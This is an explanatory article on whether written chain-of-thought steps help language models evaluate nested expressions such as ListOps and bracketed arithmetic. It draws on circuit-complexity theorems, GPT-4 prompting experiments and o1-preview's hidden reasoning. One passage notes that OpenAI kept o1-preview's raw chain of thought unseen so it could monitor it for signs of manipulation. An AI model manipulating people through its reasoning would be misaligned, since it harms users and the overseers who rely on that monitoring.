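# Does chain-of-thought reasoning help language models evaluate nested symbolic expressions? The evidence from o1-preview and other models

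## What are compositional symbolic tasks, and what counts as explicit reasoning?

A compositional symbolic task is a problem in a small formal notation that is solved by working out its parts and combining the results. In bracketed arithmetic, for example, evaluating (12+(3-(4+5))) means adding 4 and 5, subtracting the result from 3, and then adding 12. Researchers give such problems to language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few lines of code can solve any of these problems, but language models have often got them wrong. Since 2022, researchers have extensively studied whether the models do better when they write out their working first.

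### Nested expressions and their values

An operator is a symbol that stands for a rule, such as + or MAX (take the largest). Its operands are the things the rule applies to, and an operator together with its operands is an operation. An operand can be a plain value, such as 4, or another operation, in which case the expression is nested. A leaf operation has only plain values as operands, so it can be computed immediately. In the expression above, the only leaf operation is (4+5). The nesting depth is the number of operations on the longest path from the outermost operation down to a leaf operation, which is three here.

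Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, put this formally. A formula has the shape f = o(a₁, …, aₙ), where o is an operator and each argument a is either an atomic element, such as an integer, or another formula, and every formula has exactly one final value. If v stands for "the value of", two lines are enough to define it:

- v(e) = e, when e is a plain value
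- v(o(a₁, …, aₙ)) = o(v(a₁), …, v(aₙ))

Because of the second line, the value of a nested expression depends only on the values of its parts, not on how those values were obtained. Replacing (4+5) with 9 or (10-1), for example, doesn't change the value of the whole expression.

This freedom to substitute gives a simple procedure. Find a leaf operation, compute it, write the result in its place, and repeat until a single value is left. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti also use the bracketed sum in an earlier paper on open models, *Assessing the Emergent Symbolic Reasoning Abilities of Llama Large Language Models* (2024), and it reduces like this:

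```
(12+(3-(4+5)))
(12+(3-9))        4+5 = 9
(12+(-6))         3-9 = -6
6                 12-6 = 6
```

Here the order is fixed because each line contains only one leaf operation. When an expression contains several, evaluating them in any order gives the same result. Computer scientists call a set of rewriting rules convergent if applying them always terminates and gives the same final result regardless of the order.

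### ListOps

Nangia and Bowman (2018) created *ListOps*, the best-known task of this kind, to test whether certain neural networks could discover the structure of an expression without being shown it. Their Python script generates nested lists of single digits, with an operator at the start of each list and a closing bracket at the end. The four operators are MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SUM_MOD or SM, which adds up the list and keeps the last digit of the total. The answer is always a single digit. They kept the operators easy so that a network's failures would point to trouble with the structure rather than with the arithmetic.

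Later studies of language models mostly use a version without the median. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems*, give an instance that reduces as follows:

```
[MIN [MAX 2 4 5 6 7] [SM 1 0 2 9 3] 2 1 3]
[MIN 7 [SM 1 0 2 9 3] 2 1 3]     the largest of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 is 7
[MIN 7 5 2 1 3]                  1+0+2+9+3 = 15, last digit 5
1                                the smallest of 7, 5, 2, 1, 3 is 1
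```

The expression has a nesting depth of two and starts with two leaf operations. Doing the SM before the MAX would change only the second line.

A model could have answered this example correctly by ignoring both inner lists and picking the smallest remaining digit. The outer operator is MIN and the outer list contains a plain 1, so the answer had to be 1 or 0 whatever the inner lists came to. Blind guessing also succeeds about one time in ten when the ten possible answers are evenly spread. A correct answer to one ListOps problem is therefore weak evidence that a model can evaluate nested expressions, so researchers measure accuracy over hundreds of problems.

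Hundreds of these problems are easy to generate. Changing only the thirteen digits in the example gives ten trillion variants, so a newly generated problem is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. The program that generates each problem also computes its answer, so grading requires no judgement. The task requires almost no knowledge of the world, since the usual prompt explains the three operators in one sentence.

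Researchers can also set the difficulty. In the GPT-4 study Petruzzellis and colleagues turned two dials, the nesting depth and the number of operands per operation, and gave each the values two, three and four, which makes nine grades of problem. The dials work together. If every operand above the bottom level is itself an operation, an expression with k operands per operation and depth d contains (kᵈ - 1)/(k - 1) operations. That is 3 operations for two operands at depth two, and 85 for four operands at depth four. (Generated expressions usually stay below this ceiling, because many operands are plain numbers.)

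Papers define "depth" differently. Nangia and Bowman reported an average tree depth of 9.6, but their tree adds list elements one at a time, so a long flat list also counts as deep. Notation also varies. The GPT-4 prompts ran the digits together, as in [MAX24567], so the reader has to know that 24567 is five numbers. For the Llama study, Petruzzellis and colleagues switched to the form MAX(3, 9, 1), because earlier work had found that a formula's notation can strongly affect how well such models do arithmetic.

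The same group tests models on arithmetic with positive and negative integers of up to two digits. To prevent long numbers, they keep only the sign and last two digits of each intermediate result, so -16 times -37 gives 92 instead of 592. The task requires models to calculate as well as keep track of the brackets, so it is worth distinguishing between the two kinds of error when a model fails.

### Answering directly and writing out steps

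Language models process text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or brackets. In one forward pass, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

In direct answering, the model gives its final answer without writing any intermediate steps. For ListOps that answer is one digit, so the model has to do the whole calculation in one pass through a fixed number of layers, however large the expression is. In the GPT-4 study, the prompt ended with "The final result is", so the model only had to supply the number. Two variants of the prompt also asked for a direct answer. One described the model as a brilliant mathematician, and the other included three example formulas with their answers but no working.

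A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited such chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. Their baseline prompt contained example questions followed only by final answers. One question asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer given is 11. The chain-of-thought prompt uses the same question, but the answer first notes that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such examples were enough to make a large model write out its steps on new questions, with no further training.

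For nested expressions the natural steps are the lines of the reduction. Petruzzellis and colleagues wrote their examples in two styles. Symbolic chain of thought is a bare string of equalities:

```
[MIN[MAX243]4[MAX937]] = [MIN[MAX243]49] = [MIN449] = 4
```

Verbal chain of thought uses the same kind of lines but adds a short English sentence before each, explaining that the next line simplifies a part with no brackets inside it.

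Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no examples. They put the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. Then they ran the model again on the question, its reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get an answer that a program can read.

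Self-consistency can be added to either kind of prompt. A model normally picks the most likely token at each step, which produces one chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled tokens with some randomness instead, collected 40 chains for each question, and kept only the most frequent final answer. They expected correct chains to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. Voting should correct occasional errors, but it can't correct an error that the model makes nearly every time. The GPT-4 study drew 5 chains per problem instead of 40 to save money, so its self-consistency figures may understate how well the method works.

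Explicit reasoning is text that the model produces before its answer and that later forward passes take as input. An explanation written after the answer does not count, because it comes too late to affect the answer. Computation inside a single pass does not count either. An experiment's label does not reliably show whether the model reasoned explicitly. When Petruzzellis and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat, an open model from 2023, a plain prompt with no request for steps, it wrote out steps anyway, and adding "think step by step" brought no further gain. Because the model reasoned explicitly under both prompts, comparing them cannot show whether explicit reasoning helps.

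### What OpenAI disclosed about o1-preview

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, without needing a special prompt. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI released an early and influential example, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, as a first version of o1.

The fullest public account of the method is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a short research post from the same day. According to the post, the model learned through reinforcement learning to break hard steps into simpler ones, to notice and correct its mistakes, and to change approach when one fails. Its results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time spent thinking on each question. In the system card, a safety report released alongside the post, OpenAI (2024) added that the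 training data mixed public and licensed material with datasets made in-house. The company did not publish the reward, the training problems or the size of the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether o1-preview practised on bracketed formulas.

OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw chain of thought and showed ChatGPT users a summary written by a model. It said it wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the chain to please users, and that it did not want to show users unpolished thoughts. It also cited competitive advantage. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected on the day of the release that developers could no longer see how the model reached a result.

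Users could see how long the hidden chain was because its reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make it up, were billed as output. Willison reported that o1-preview had an output limit of 32,768 tokens and that OpenAI advised allowing about 25,000 for reasoning. In OpenAI's later developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a sample response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. According to the same guide, a model can hit its limit before it has written any visible answer. In a test on long expressions, that would look like a wrong answer even though the model had run out of tokens.

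When OpenAI (2024) announced o1-preview, it allowed paying ChatGPT users 30 messages a week, which it raised to 50 within days, and gave API access only to its heaviest customers. These limits made it hard for outsiders to run large experiments. Outsiders can no longer run new experiments on the model, because OpenAI withdrew it from the API on 28 July 2025, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. The recommended successor, o3, is due to be withdrawn on 11 December 2026.

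The effect of hidden chain-of-thought reasoning is also hard to isolate in o1-preview, which had no setting to turn it off. Researchers had to compare o1-preview with a different model, usually GPT-4o, and any gap between the two could come from the long chain of thought, the rest of the training, or both. Some current OpenAI models allow reasoning effort to be set to "none", so an experimenter can run the same model with and without its hidden chain.

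### Higher accuracy and a general procedure

Researchers can test whether writing steps raises accuracy by having a model answer the same problems with and without steps and comparing the scores. It is harder to find out whether the steps follow a general procedure that solves any expression by computing leaf operations and substituting the results until nothing is left to compute. Such a procedure should also work on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the model's training data or prompt. For nested expressions, the usual test is depth generalisation, which means solving expressions nested more deeply than any the model has been trained on or shown.

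A model can gain a lot of accuracy without having such a procedure. If writing out steps helps on shallow formulas but not on deep ones, average accuracy still rises. Petruzzellis and colleagues interpret their GPT-4 results in roughly this way.

Falling accuracy on larger problems does not show that a model lacks a sound procedure. Suppose a model follows the right procedure and gets each operation right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and each one makes the answer wrong, it will solve 97% of expressions with 3 operations but only about 43% of those with 85. (In ListOps, some errors don't affect the answer, since a wrong value may be too small to change the result of a MAX.) One would also expect accuracy to fall in a model with no sound procedure. To distinguish the two, one can check whether the error rate per operation stays constant as expressions grow, or read the steps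 and find where they go wrong. Outsiders could do only the first with o1-preview.

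## Why should writing out intermediate steps help?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small subnetwork then transforms the result. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time, so a model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of work per forward pass, however long the prompt is.

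Nested expressions also take rounds to evaluate. For example, (12+(3-(4+5))) takes three when worked from the inside out. A model that answers directly seems bound to fail if an expression needs more rounds than the model has layers.

This argument is flawed because the model need not follow the usual procedure. Removing the brackets turns the expression into the single sum 12+3-4-5, and a transformer can add a long row of numbers in very few layers. It only has to work out each number's sign first, by counting the minus signs that apply to it. Formulas with only additions and subtractions therefore need only a few rounds, however deeply they nest. To prove that written steps are necessary, one has to show that harder formulas have no such shortcut. That is a question for computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires.

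### Constant depth and logarithmic depth

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how much of the work is serial. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how quickly size and depth grow with n.

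In the two classes of problems that matter here, circuit size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. A gate may have any number of inputs, and there is an extra type, the majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, so TC0 circuits can add up n numbers or match up brackets. The depth is the same for ten inputs as for ten billion.
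- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, using gates with at most two inputs. Doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels. With k levels of two-input gates, the output can depend on at most 2ᵏ input bits, so a circuit needs at least 20 levels to take account of a million.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but nobody has proved it.

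A transformer that answers directly can be simulated by a TC0 circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), outlines the standard argument, which replaces each part of each layer with a small equivalent circuit and joins the circuits together. The hardest part to replace is the averaging of n numbers in the attention step, which majority gates can do in constant depth. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has constant depth.

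### Why direct answers should eventually fail

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to nested arithmetic. Its expressions use brackets, the four operators +, -, × and ÷, and integers modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. Modulo 5, for example, 2+3 is 0, and 2÷3 is 4, because 3×4 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 2. Every value is then one of p tokens, so numbers can't grow long.

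Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. Under that assumption, for any prime p, any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is an input length n at which no transformer with L layers and width at most Q(n) evaluates every expression correctly. (Width is how many numbers the network keeps for each token.) So if the number of layers is fixed, widening the network as the expressions get longer is not enough unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem needs some limit on size because a network of unlimited size could store all the answers.

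The theorem also assumes that each number inside the network has only about log n bits, since otherwise a single number could hold the entire input. Feng and colleagues consider this realistic because actual systems use 16 or 32 bits per number and read thousands of tokens.

They prove the theorem by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is to find the value of a Boolean formula, such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)). Buss proved in 1987 that this problem is complete for NC1. In other words, it belongs to NC1, and a simple translation can turn any other NC1 problem into it. Feng and colleagues then translate Boolean formulas into arithmetic:

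- NOT a becomes 1 - a
- a AND b becomes a × b
- a OR b becomes 1 - (1 - a) × (1 - b)

In the example, 1 AND 0 becomes 1×0 = 0, NOT 0 becomes 1-0 = 1, and the OR of the two becomes 1-(1-0)×(1-1) = 1, the correct truth value. The results are always 0 or 1, so the choice of p makes no difference. A TC0 circuit can do the translation, because it only has to match brackets and insert symbols.

Suppose a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width could evaluate every arithmetic expression. Applying the translation first would then give a TC0 circuit for evaluating Boolean formulas, and hence one for every problem in NC1. TC0 would therefore equal NC1, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

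The argument also applies to ListOps, because on the digits 0 and 1, MIN behaves like AND and MAX like OR. One can first remove each NOT by swapping AND with OR inside its brackets and flipping the values there, which again only requires counting. Nested MIN and MAX lists are therefore at least as hard to evaluate as Boolean formulas, even though nested sums and differences are not.

This argument assumes that nesting can go arbitrarily deep. The ListOps problems that Petruzzellis and colleagues gave GPT-4 had a nesting depth of at most four. Those problems can be solved in four rounds of parallel work, which fit within a transformer of a few dozen layers, so the theorem would not explain a model's errors on them when it answers directly.

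### How written steps get around the limit

Feng and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 concerns the same task with written steps, and it requires no unproved assumption. For any prime p and any maximum length n, there is a transformer with five layers, and a width that does not depend on n, that writes out a correct solution to every expression up to that length. At each step it computes the leftmost leaf operation and copies the rest of the line. Modulo 11, a solution looks like this:

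```
1+5×(1-2)
= 1+5×10      1-2 = -1, which is 10 modulo 11
= 1+6         5×10 = 50, which is 6 modulo 11
= 7
```

The proof uses a network whose weights are set by hand. The network counts the equals signs so far and the tokens since the last one, which gives the current line and the position within it. Attention then retrieves the tokens at the matching position in the previous line. Five tokens are enough to determine whether an operation can be computed yet: the two numbers, the operator between them and the neighbour on either side. In the first line above, 1+5 has to wait because a × follows it. A lookup table gives both this decision and the result of the operation. The fourth layer discards every computable operation except the leftmost, and the fifth copies everything that stays the same.

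Each new token therefore requires only local checks and copying, so five layers are enough for an expression of any length. The fixed width can still be large because the lookup table grows roughly with the sixth power of p, and 11^6 is about 1.8 million.

The network also has to be able to reread what it has written. Feng and colleagues prove that recurrent networks of constant size, which read a text token by token and carry forward a fixed amount of memory, can't solve the task in this format. That memory can't hold a long line while the network copies it out.

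Their two theorems are compatible because of what they call effective depth. In direct answering, the longest series of dependent computations is L layers. When the model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a later token can depend on L layers of work, then another L layers, and so on. The solution above has 12 tokens after the first line, so a five-layer network does up to 60 layers of work in sequence while writing it. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning tokens add depth in the same way, since they also return to the network as input. (Whether real models make use of what the tokens contain, or only of the extra passes, is an empirical question.)

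### How many steps are enough?

The chain of thought in Theorem 3.3 is long because every line repeats what is left of the expression. A fully bracketed expression with m two-operand operations has 4m+1 symbols, and each step removes four. If each symbol is one token, the whole solution takes 2m² tokens, including the equals signs. That is 72 tokens for 6 operations, 648 for 18, and 32,768 for 128. The last figure equals o1-preview's output limit.

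Other formats can be much shorter, and theorists have worked out what different lengths make possible. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing about one token for each of the machine's steps. Their construction assumes slightly idealised attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. Combining their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey gives this scale:

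| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row means that a very short chain of thought does not help with large expressions. For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier placed such transformers in a somewhat larger class, problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and noted that they knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite the tighter result.

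A Turing machine can evaluate a nested expression with single-digit values in about n steps. It reads the expression once from left to right, storing the unfinished operation at each opening bracket and retrieving it at the matching closing bracket. A chain of about n tokens is therefore enough. Feng and colleagues' solutions are quadratic in length because they use a readable format in which each step is easy.

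*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a minimum length for the chain of thought in iterated composition, where the model has to apply functions one after another, each to the previous result. The length must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the problem's size.

### What small trained transformers learned

Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to see whether they could learn what the theorems show is possible. The expressions had 4, 5 or 6 operators and used numbers modulo 11. For each number of operators there were a million training samples and 100,000 test samples, with no duplicates between the two sets. Some models learned from expressions with complete written solutions, and the others from expressions with only the final answer.

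The models that wrote out steps were nearly perfect at all three sizes with only three layers, two fewer than in the theorem. Those that answered directly were much less accurate, even with five layers, and their accuracy fell as the expressions got longer. Across this task and three others (linear equations and two problems about sequences), accuracy without steps was mostly below 60%. Extra layers usually helped the models that answered directly.

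Memorising the training set cannot explain why the models succeed when they write out steps. Five numbers and four operators can be combined in about 41 million ways even before adding brackets, so a million samples cover only a small part of them. A three-layer model also still scored above 95% when Feng and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training solutions by leaving out a step and changing a token.

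They regard the results as verifying their theory. The results fit it, but a formula with six operators is a small, finite problem, and Theorem 3.1 does not rule out solving it with five layers. The direct models may have failed because they were harder to train. They received feedback on a single answer token per expression, while the models that wrote steps received it on every token of the solution. This experiment cannot separate what a network of this size can represent from what it can learn from answers alone.

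Feng and colleagues also trained a three-layer model on solutions to expressions with 1 to 15 operators and tested it on expressions with 16, 17 or 18. It still performed well, which they take as a sign that it had learned the procedure to some extent. But the increase from 15 operators to 18 is small, and many expressions with 18 operators nest less deeply than some with 15, so the test provides little evidence about generalisation to deeper nesting.

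### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 3.1 assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which remains unproved even though AI systems have settled many old problems in complexity theory this year. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same assumption for a hardness result and describes it as widely believed but unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists stronger lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow judged that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

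Wide belief in a hypothesis is decent evidence for it, but the hypothesis can still be false. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers introduced the hypothesis in 1999, and many hardness results assumed it.

There is also a limit that requires no assumption. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a task in which the model has to apply L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before. They let H stand for the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), d for the dimension of each head and p for the number of bits of precision. The product Hdp measures how much information a token can take in per layer. They proved that a transformer with L layers can't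 solve the task when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(-4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. Their proof relies on this limited flow of information and on the fact that each token can draw only on earlier ones.

The bound has no bearing on prompts of realistic length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, rearranged it to find the shortest prompt at which it guarantees failure, which is (Hdp)^(2^(4L)) tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, has an Hdp of 57,344, so the prompt would need about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the figure is about 10^(10^77.8). Even for a single-layer network with the smaller model's Hdp, the bound guarantees failure only from about 10^76 tokens. Kurtulush therefore uses the bound only to motivate experiments on how accuracy changes with serial depth.

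*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* has a similar gap between theory and practice. It proves that a single layer cannot compose two functions, but only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Yet its appendix gives anecdotal examples of large models failing at composition on short prompts. Real models fail on problems much smaller than those these theorems cover, so something else must explain the failures, such as what the models learned in training.

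Theorem 3.1 guarantees that for each network there is some expression length at which it gets at least one expression wrong. It doesn't give that length, so it can't be used to predict the nesting depth at which a given model should fail. A model could also do well on average at a length where the theorem rules out a perfect score, for instance because many ListOps answers depend on only a few of the digits.

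The positive result, Theorem 3.3, shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text, or the reinforcement learning behind o1-preview, would find them. Feng and colleagues chose the weights by hand. They say that their theory does not cover generalisation, including whether a model that has learned from short solutions can write longer ones. Three years later, Kolaitis and Sengupta still called relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge.

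The network in the theorem also never makes a mistake, whereas a trained model's small errors add up over a long solution. Even a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right would write the 32,768 tokens for 128 operations without an error only about 4% of the time. Writing more steps therefore gives a model the serial depth it lacks but also increases the chance of an error.

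## How much does step-by-step prompting help, and on which tasks?

Petruzzellis and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether written steps help with nested expressions. They gave GPT-4 formulas of the same kinds under seven prompting methods, three that ask for a direct answer and four that elicit steps. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since its 2023 release, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between prompts is still useful because all of them were tested on the same model.

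### GPT-4 on three kinds of formula

Besides ListOps and arithmetic, the study included an algebra task, in which the model simplified sums and differences of terms such as 30xy. For example, (((30xy+33xy)+(-80xy+62xy))-62xy) comes to -17xy. Each task had 100 formulas at each of the nine difficulty levels, so every score below is an average over 900 formulas. Answers had to match the target exactly, except in algebra, where software checked whether the answer was equivalent to the target.

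| Model and prompt | Written steps? | ListOps | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | No | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4, told it is a brilliant mathematician | No | 42% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4, three examples with answers only | No | 46% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-4, symbolic worked examples | Yes | 48% | 14% | 24% |
| GPT-4, verbal worked examples | Yes | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-4, "Let's think step by step" | Yes | 71% | 49% | 39% |
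| GPT-4, the same with a vote over five chains | Yes | 79% | 58% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, "Let's think step by step" | Yes | 44% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, the same with a vote over five chains | Yes | 56% | 35% | 26% |
| Neural Data Router | No | 54% | 38% | 24% |

With 900 formulas, the random choice of formulas can move a score by about three points either way. Most of the differences between GPT-4's direct and step-by-step scores are far larger. On arithmetic, GPT-4 got almost nothing right when it answered directly and about half right when it wrote steps.

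The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On ListOps, "Let's think step by step" scores 38 points higher than the plain question and 25 points higher than the best direct prompt. The second gain is smaller because telling the model that it is a mathematician, or showing it a few answers, already raises its score without any written steps. On arithmetic, the two gains are similar (45 and 41 points) because no direct prompt scored above 8%.

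The Neural Data Router, in the last row, is a small transformer that other researchers designed to simplify formulas one piece at a time. Petruzzellis and colleagues trained it on 400,000 formulas per task, with a nesting depth of one or two. It scored above 85% on new formulas of the same difficulty and much lower on harder ones. It still beat GPT-4's direct answers on all three tasks, and GPT-4 beat it on all three only with the last two prompts.

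### Why did the worked examples help so little?

GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher on ListOps, 6 on arithmetic and 5 on algebra with worked examples in symbolic form than with answer-only examples. It did better with verbal examples, scoring 29% on arithmetic compared with 14% with symbolic ones. It did better still with no examples in the prompt.

The symbolic format probably makes each step too big. Take ((-21+47)*(38*-69)), one of the easiest arithmetic formulas in the study. Only the sign and the last two digits of each result count, so its symbolic solution is:

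```
((-21+47)*(38*-69)) = (26*(38*-69)) = (26*-22) = -72
```

After writing "26*" in the third expression, the model has to produce -22 without writing any intermediate steps. That means multiplying 38 by 69 to get 2622, dropping the first two digits and attaching the minus sign. A model free to choose its own format can write "38 × 69 = 2622" first. Petruzzellis and colleagues suspect that multiplying two-digit numbers is the hardest elementary operation in their data, and give this as a reason arithmetic gained most from written steps.

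This doesn't explain why the verbal examples did better than the symbolic ones. Their English sentences are stock phrases, such as "Simplifying the expression, it becomes", that contain none of the calculation. These phrases may help by making the text more like the training data, or by giving the model extra forward passes before it produces a number. Researchers have since tested the second idea with meaningless filler text. Either way, two chains of thought with the same intermediate results can differ a lot in how much they help.

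### Gains on easy formulas

Writing out steps helped mostly on the easier formulas. The gains were least evident on formulas with a depth of three and four operands, or a depth of four and three or four operands. This pattern was clearest for arithmetic. On ListOps the gains were spread more evenly, because GPT-4 already did quite well on the easy lists when it answered directly. Petruzzellis and colleagues concluded that the prompts made GPT-4 better at simple formulas without triggering a procedure that generalises systematically.

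That conclusion may be right, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. Their easiest example of an arithmetic formula contains 3 bracketed operations and their hardest contains 43, so accuracy would also fall steeply if the model followed a sound procedure but occasionally slipped. Direct answers to arithmetic are nearly always wrong whatever the formula's size, so writing out steps would then help a lot on easy formulas and little on hard ones, as they found. A model that had only learned to handle small formulas would produce the same pattern.

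The same group's study of Llama 2 suggests that errors in single operations are part of the problem. Petruzzellis and colleagues tested the chat model in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) along with MAmmoTH and MetaMath, two versions that other teams trained further on mathematics. All of them wrote out steps, so the study shows what limits models that reason this way. Extra training helped the largest models most on ListOps, by 9 points for MAmmoTH and 17 for MetaMath. Most of the improvement was on formulas with a nesting depth of one or two, and at depth four the mathematical versions did about as well as the original.

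The group then tested formulas with a single operation and no nesting. The largest Llama 2 was almost perfect at finding a maximum or minimum, but it was worse than the smaller Llama 2 models at adding up a list and keeping the last digit. In arithmetic, most errors came from reducing a result to its last two digits, especially when the result was negative.

### Which other tasks gain from written steps?

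If written steps help mainly by giving a model room to calculate, they should do little for tasks that need no calculation. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two ways. The researchers first searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 machine learning and language processing conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought and direct prompts on the same model and data. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

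Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On everything else, including translation, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair comparison would let direct prompting use the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts. The same objection applies to the GPT-4 study, which compared a vote over five chains of thought with single direct answers.

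Published comparisons can be a biased sample, so they also ran their own. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama, on 20 datasets. These are the averages over all the models:

| Type of task | Direct answer | Written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning (everyday language, several inferences) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
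| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |

The mathematics row understates the effect on calculation because it includes GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with or without step-by-step prompting, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the other three mathematics datasets, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's average from 40% to 76%. The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from 18.5% to 85.4%.

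The small gain on knowledge questions also came mostly from mathematical ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain from writing steps on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response.

### Planning and executing

Solving a word problem takes two stages. First one has to turn the text into a calculation (the plan), and then one has to carry the calculation out. If a witness counts 48 people and has overstated the number by 20%, the plan is 48 ÷ 1.2 and the result is 40. Sprague and colleagues separated the stages by having models write a formal plan, which was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of logical statements for logic puzzles. Then they compared three ways of getting from the plan to the answer:

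- the model gives the answer immediately after the plan
- the model works through the plan step by step
- a program executes the plan (a Python interpreter for mathematics, an automated theorem prover for logic)

For many models and datasets, having a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain from chain of thought, and most of it came when the model also worked through the plan in writing. Having a solver program carry out the plan worked better still in most cases, which led Sprague and colleagues to call chain of thought a poor but universal approximation to such solvers.

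Nested expressions need almost no planning, because the brackets already specify the order of operations and ListOps prompts explain what the operators mean. That leaves execution, where written steps help most but software is better. Researchers don't give the model tools in these experiments because they want to know what it can work out by itself.

Written steps also don't make the individual calculations easy. GSM8K-Hard, one of the datasets in the study, consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. When GPT-4o wrote steps, it solved 95.8% of the original problems but only 60.3% of the versions with larger numbers. Both versions require the same plan, and an interpreter can multiply the larger numbers just as easily.

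### Accuracy and the number of steps

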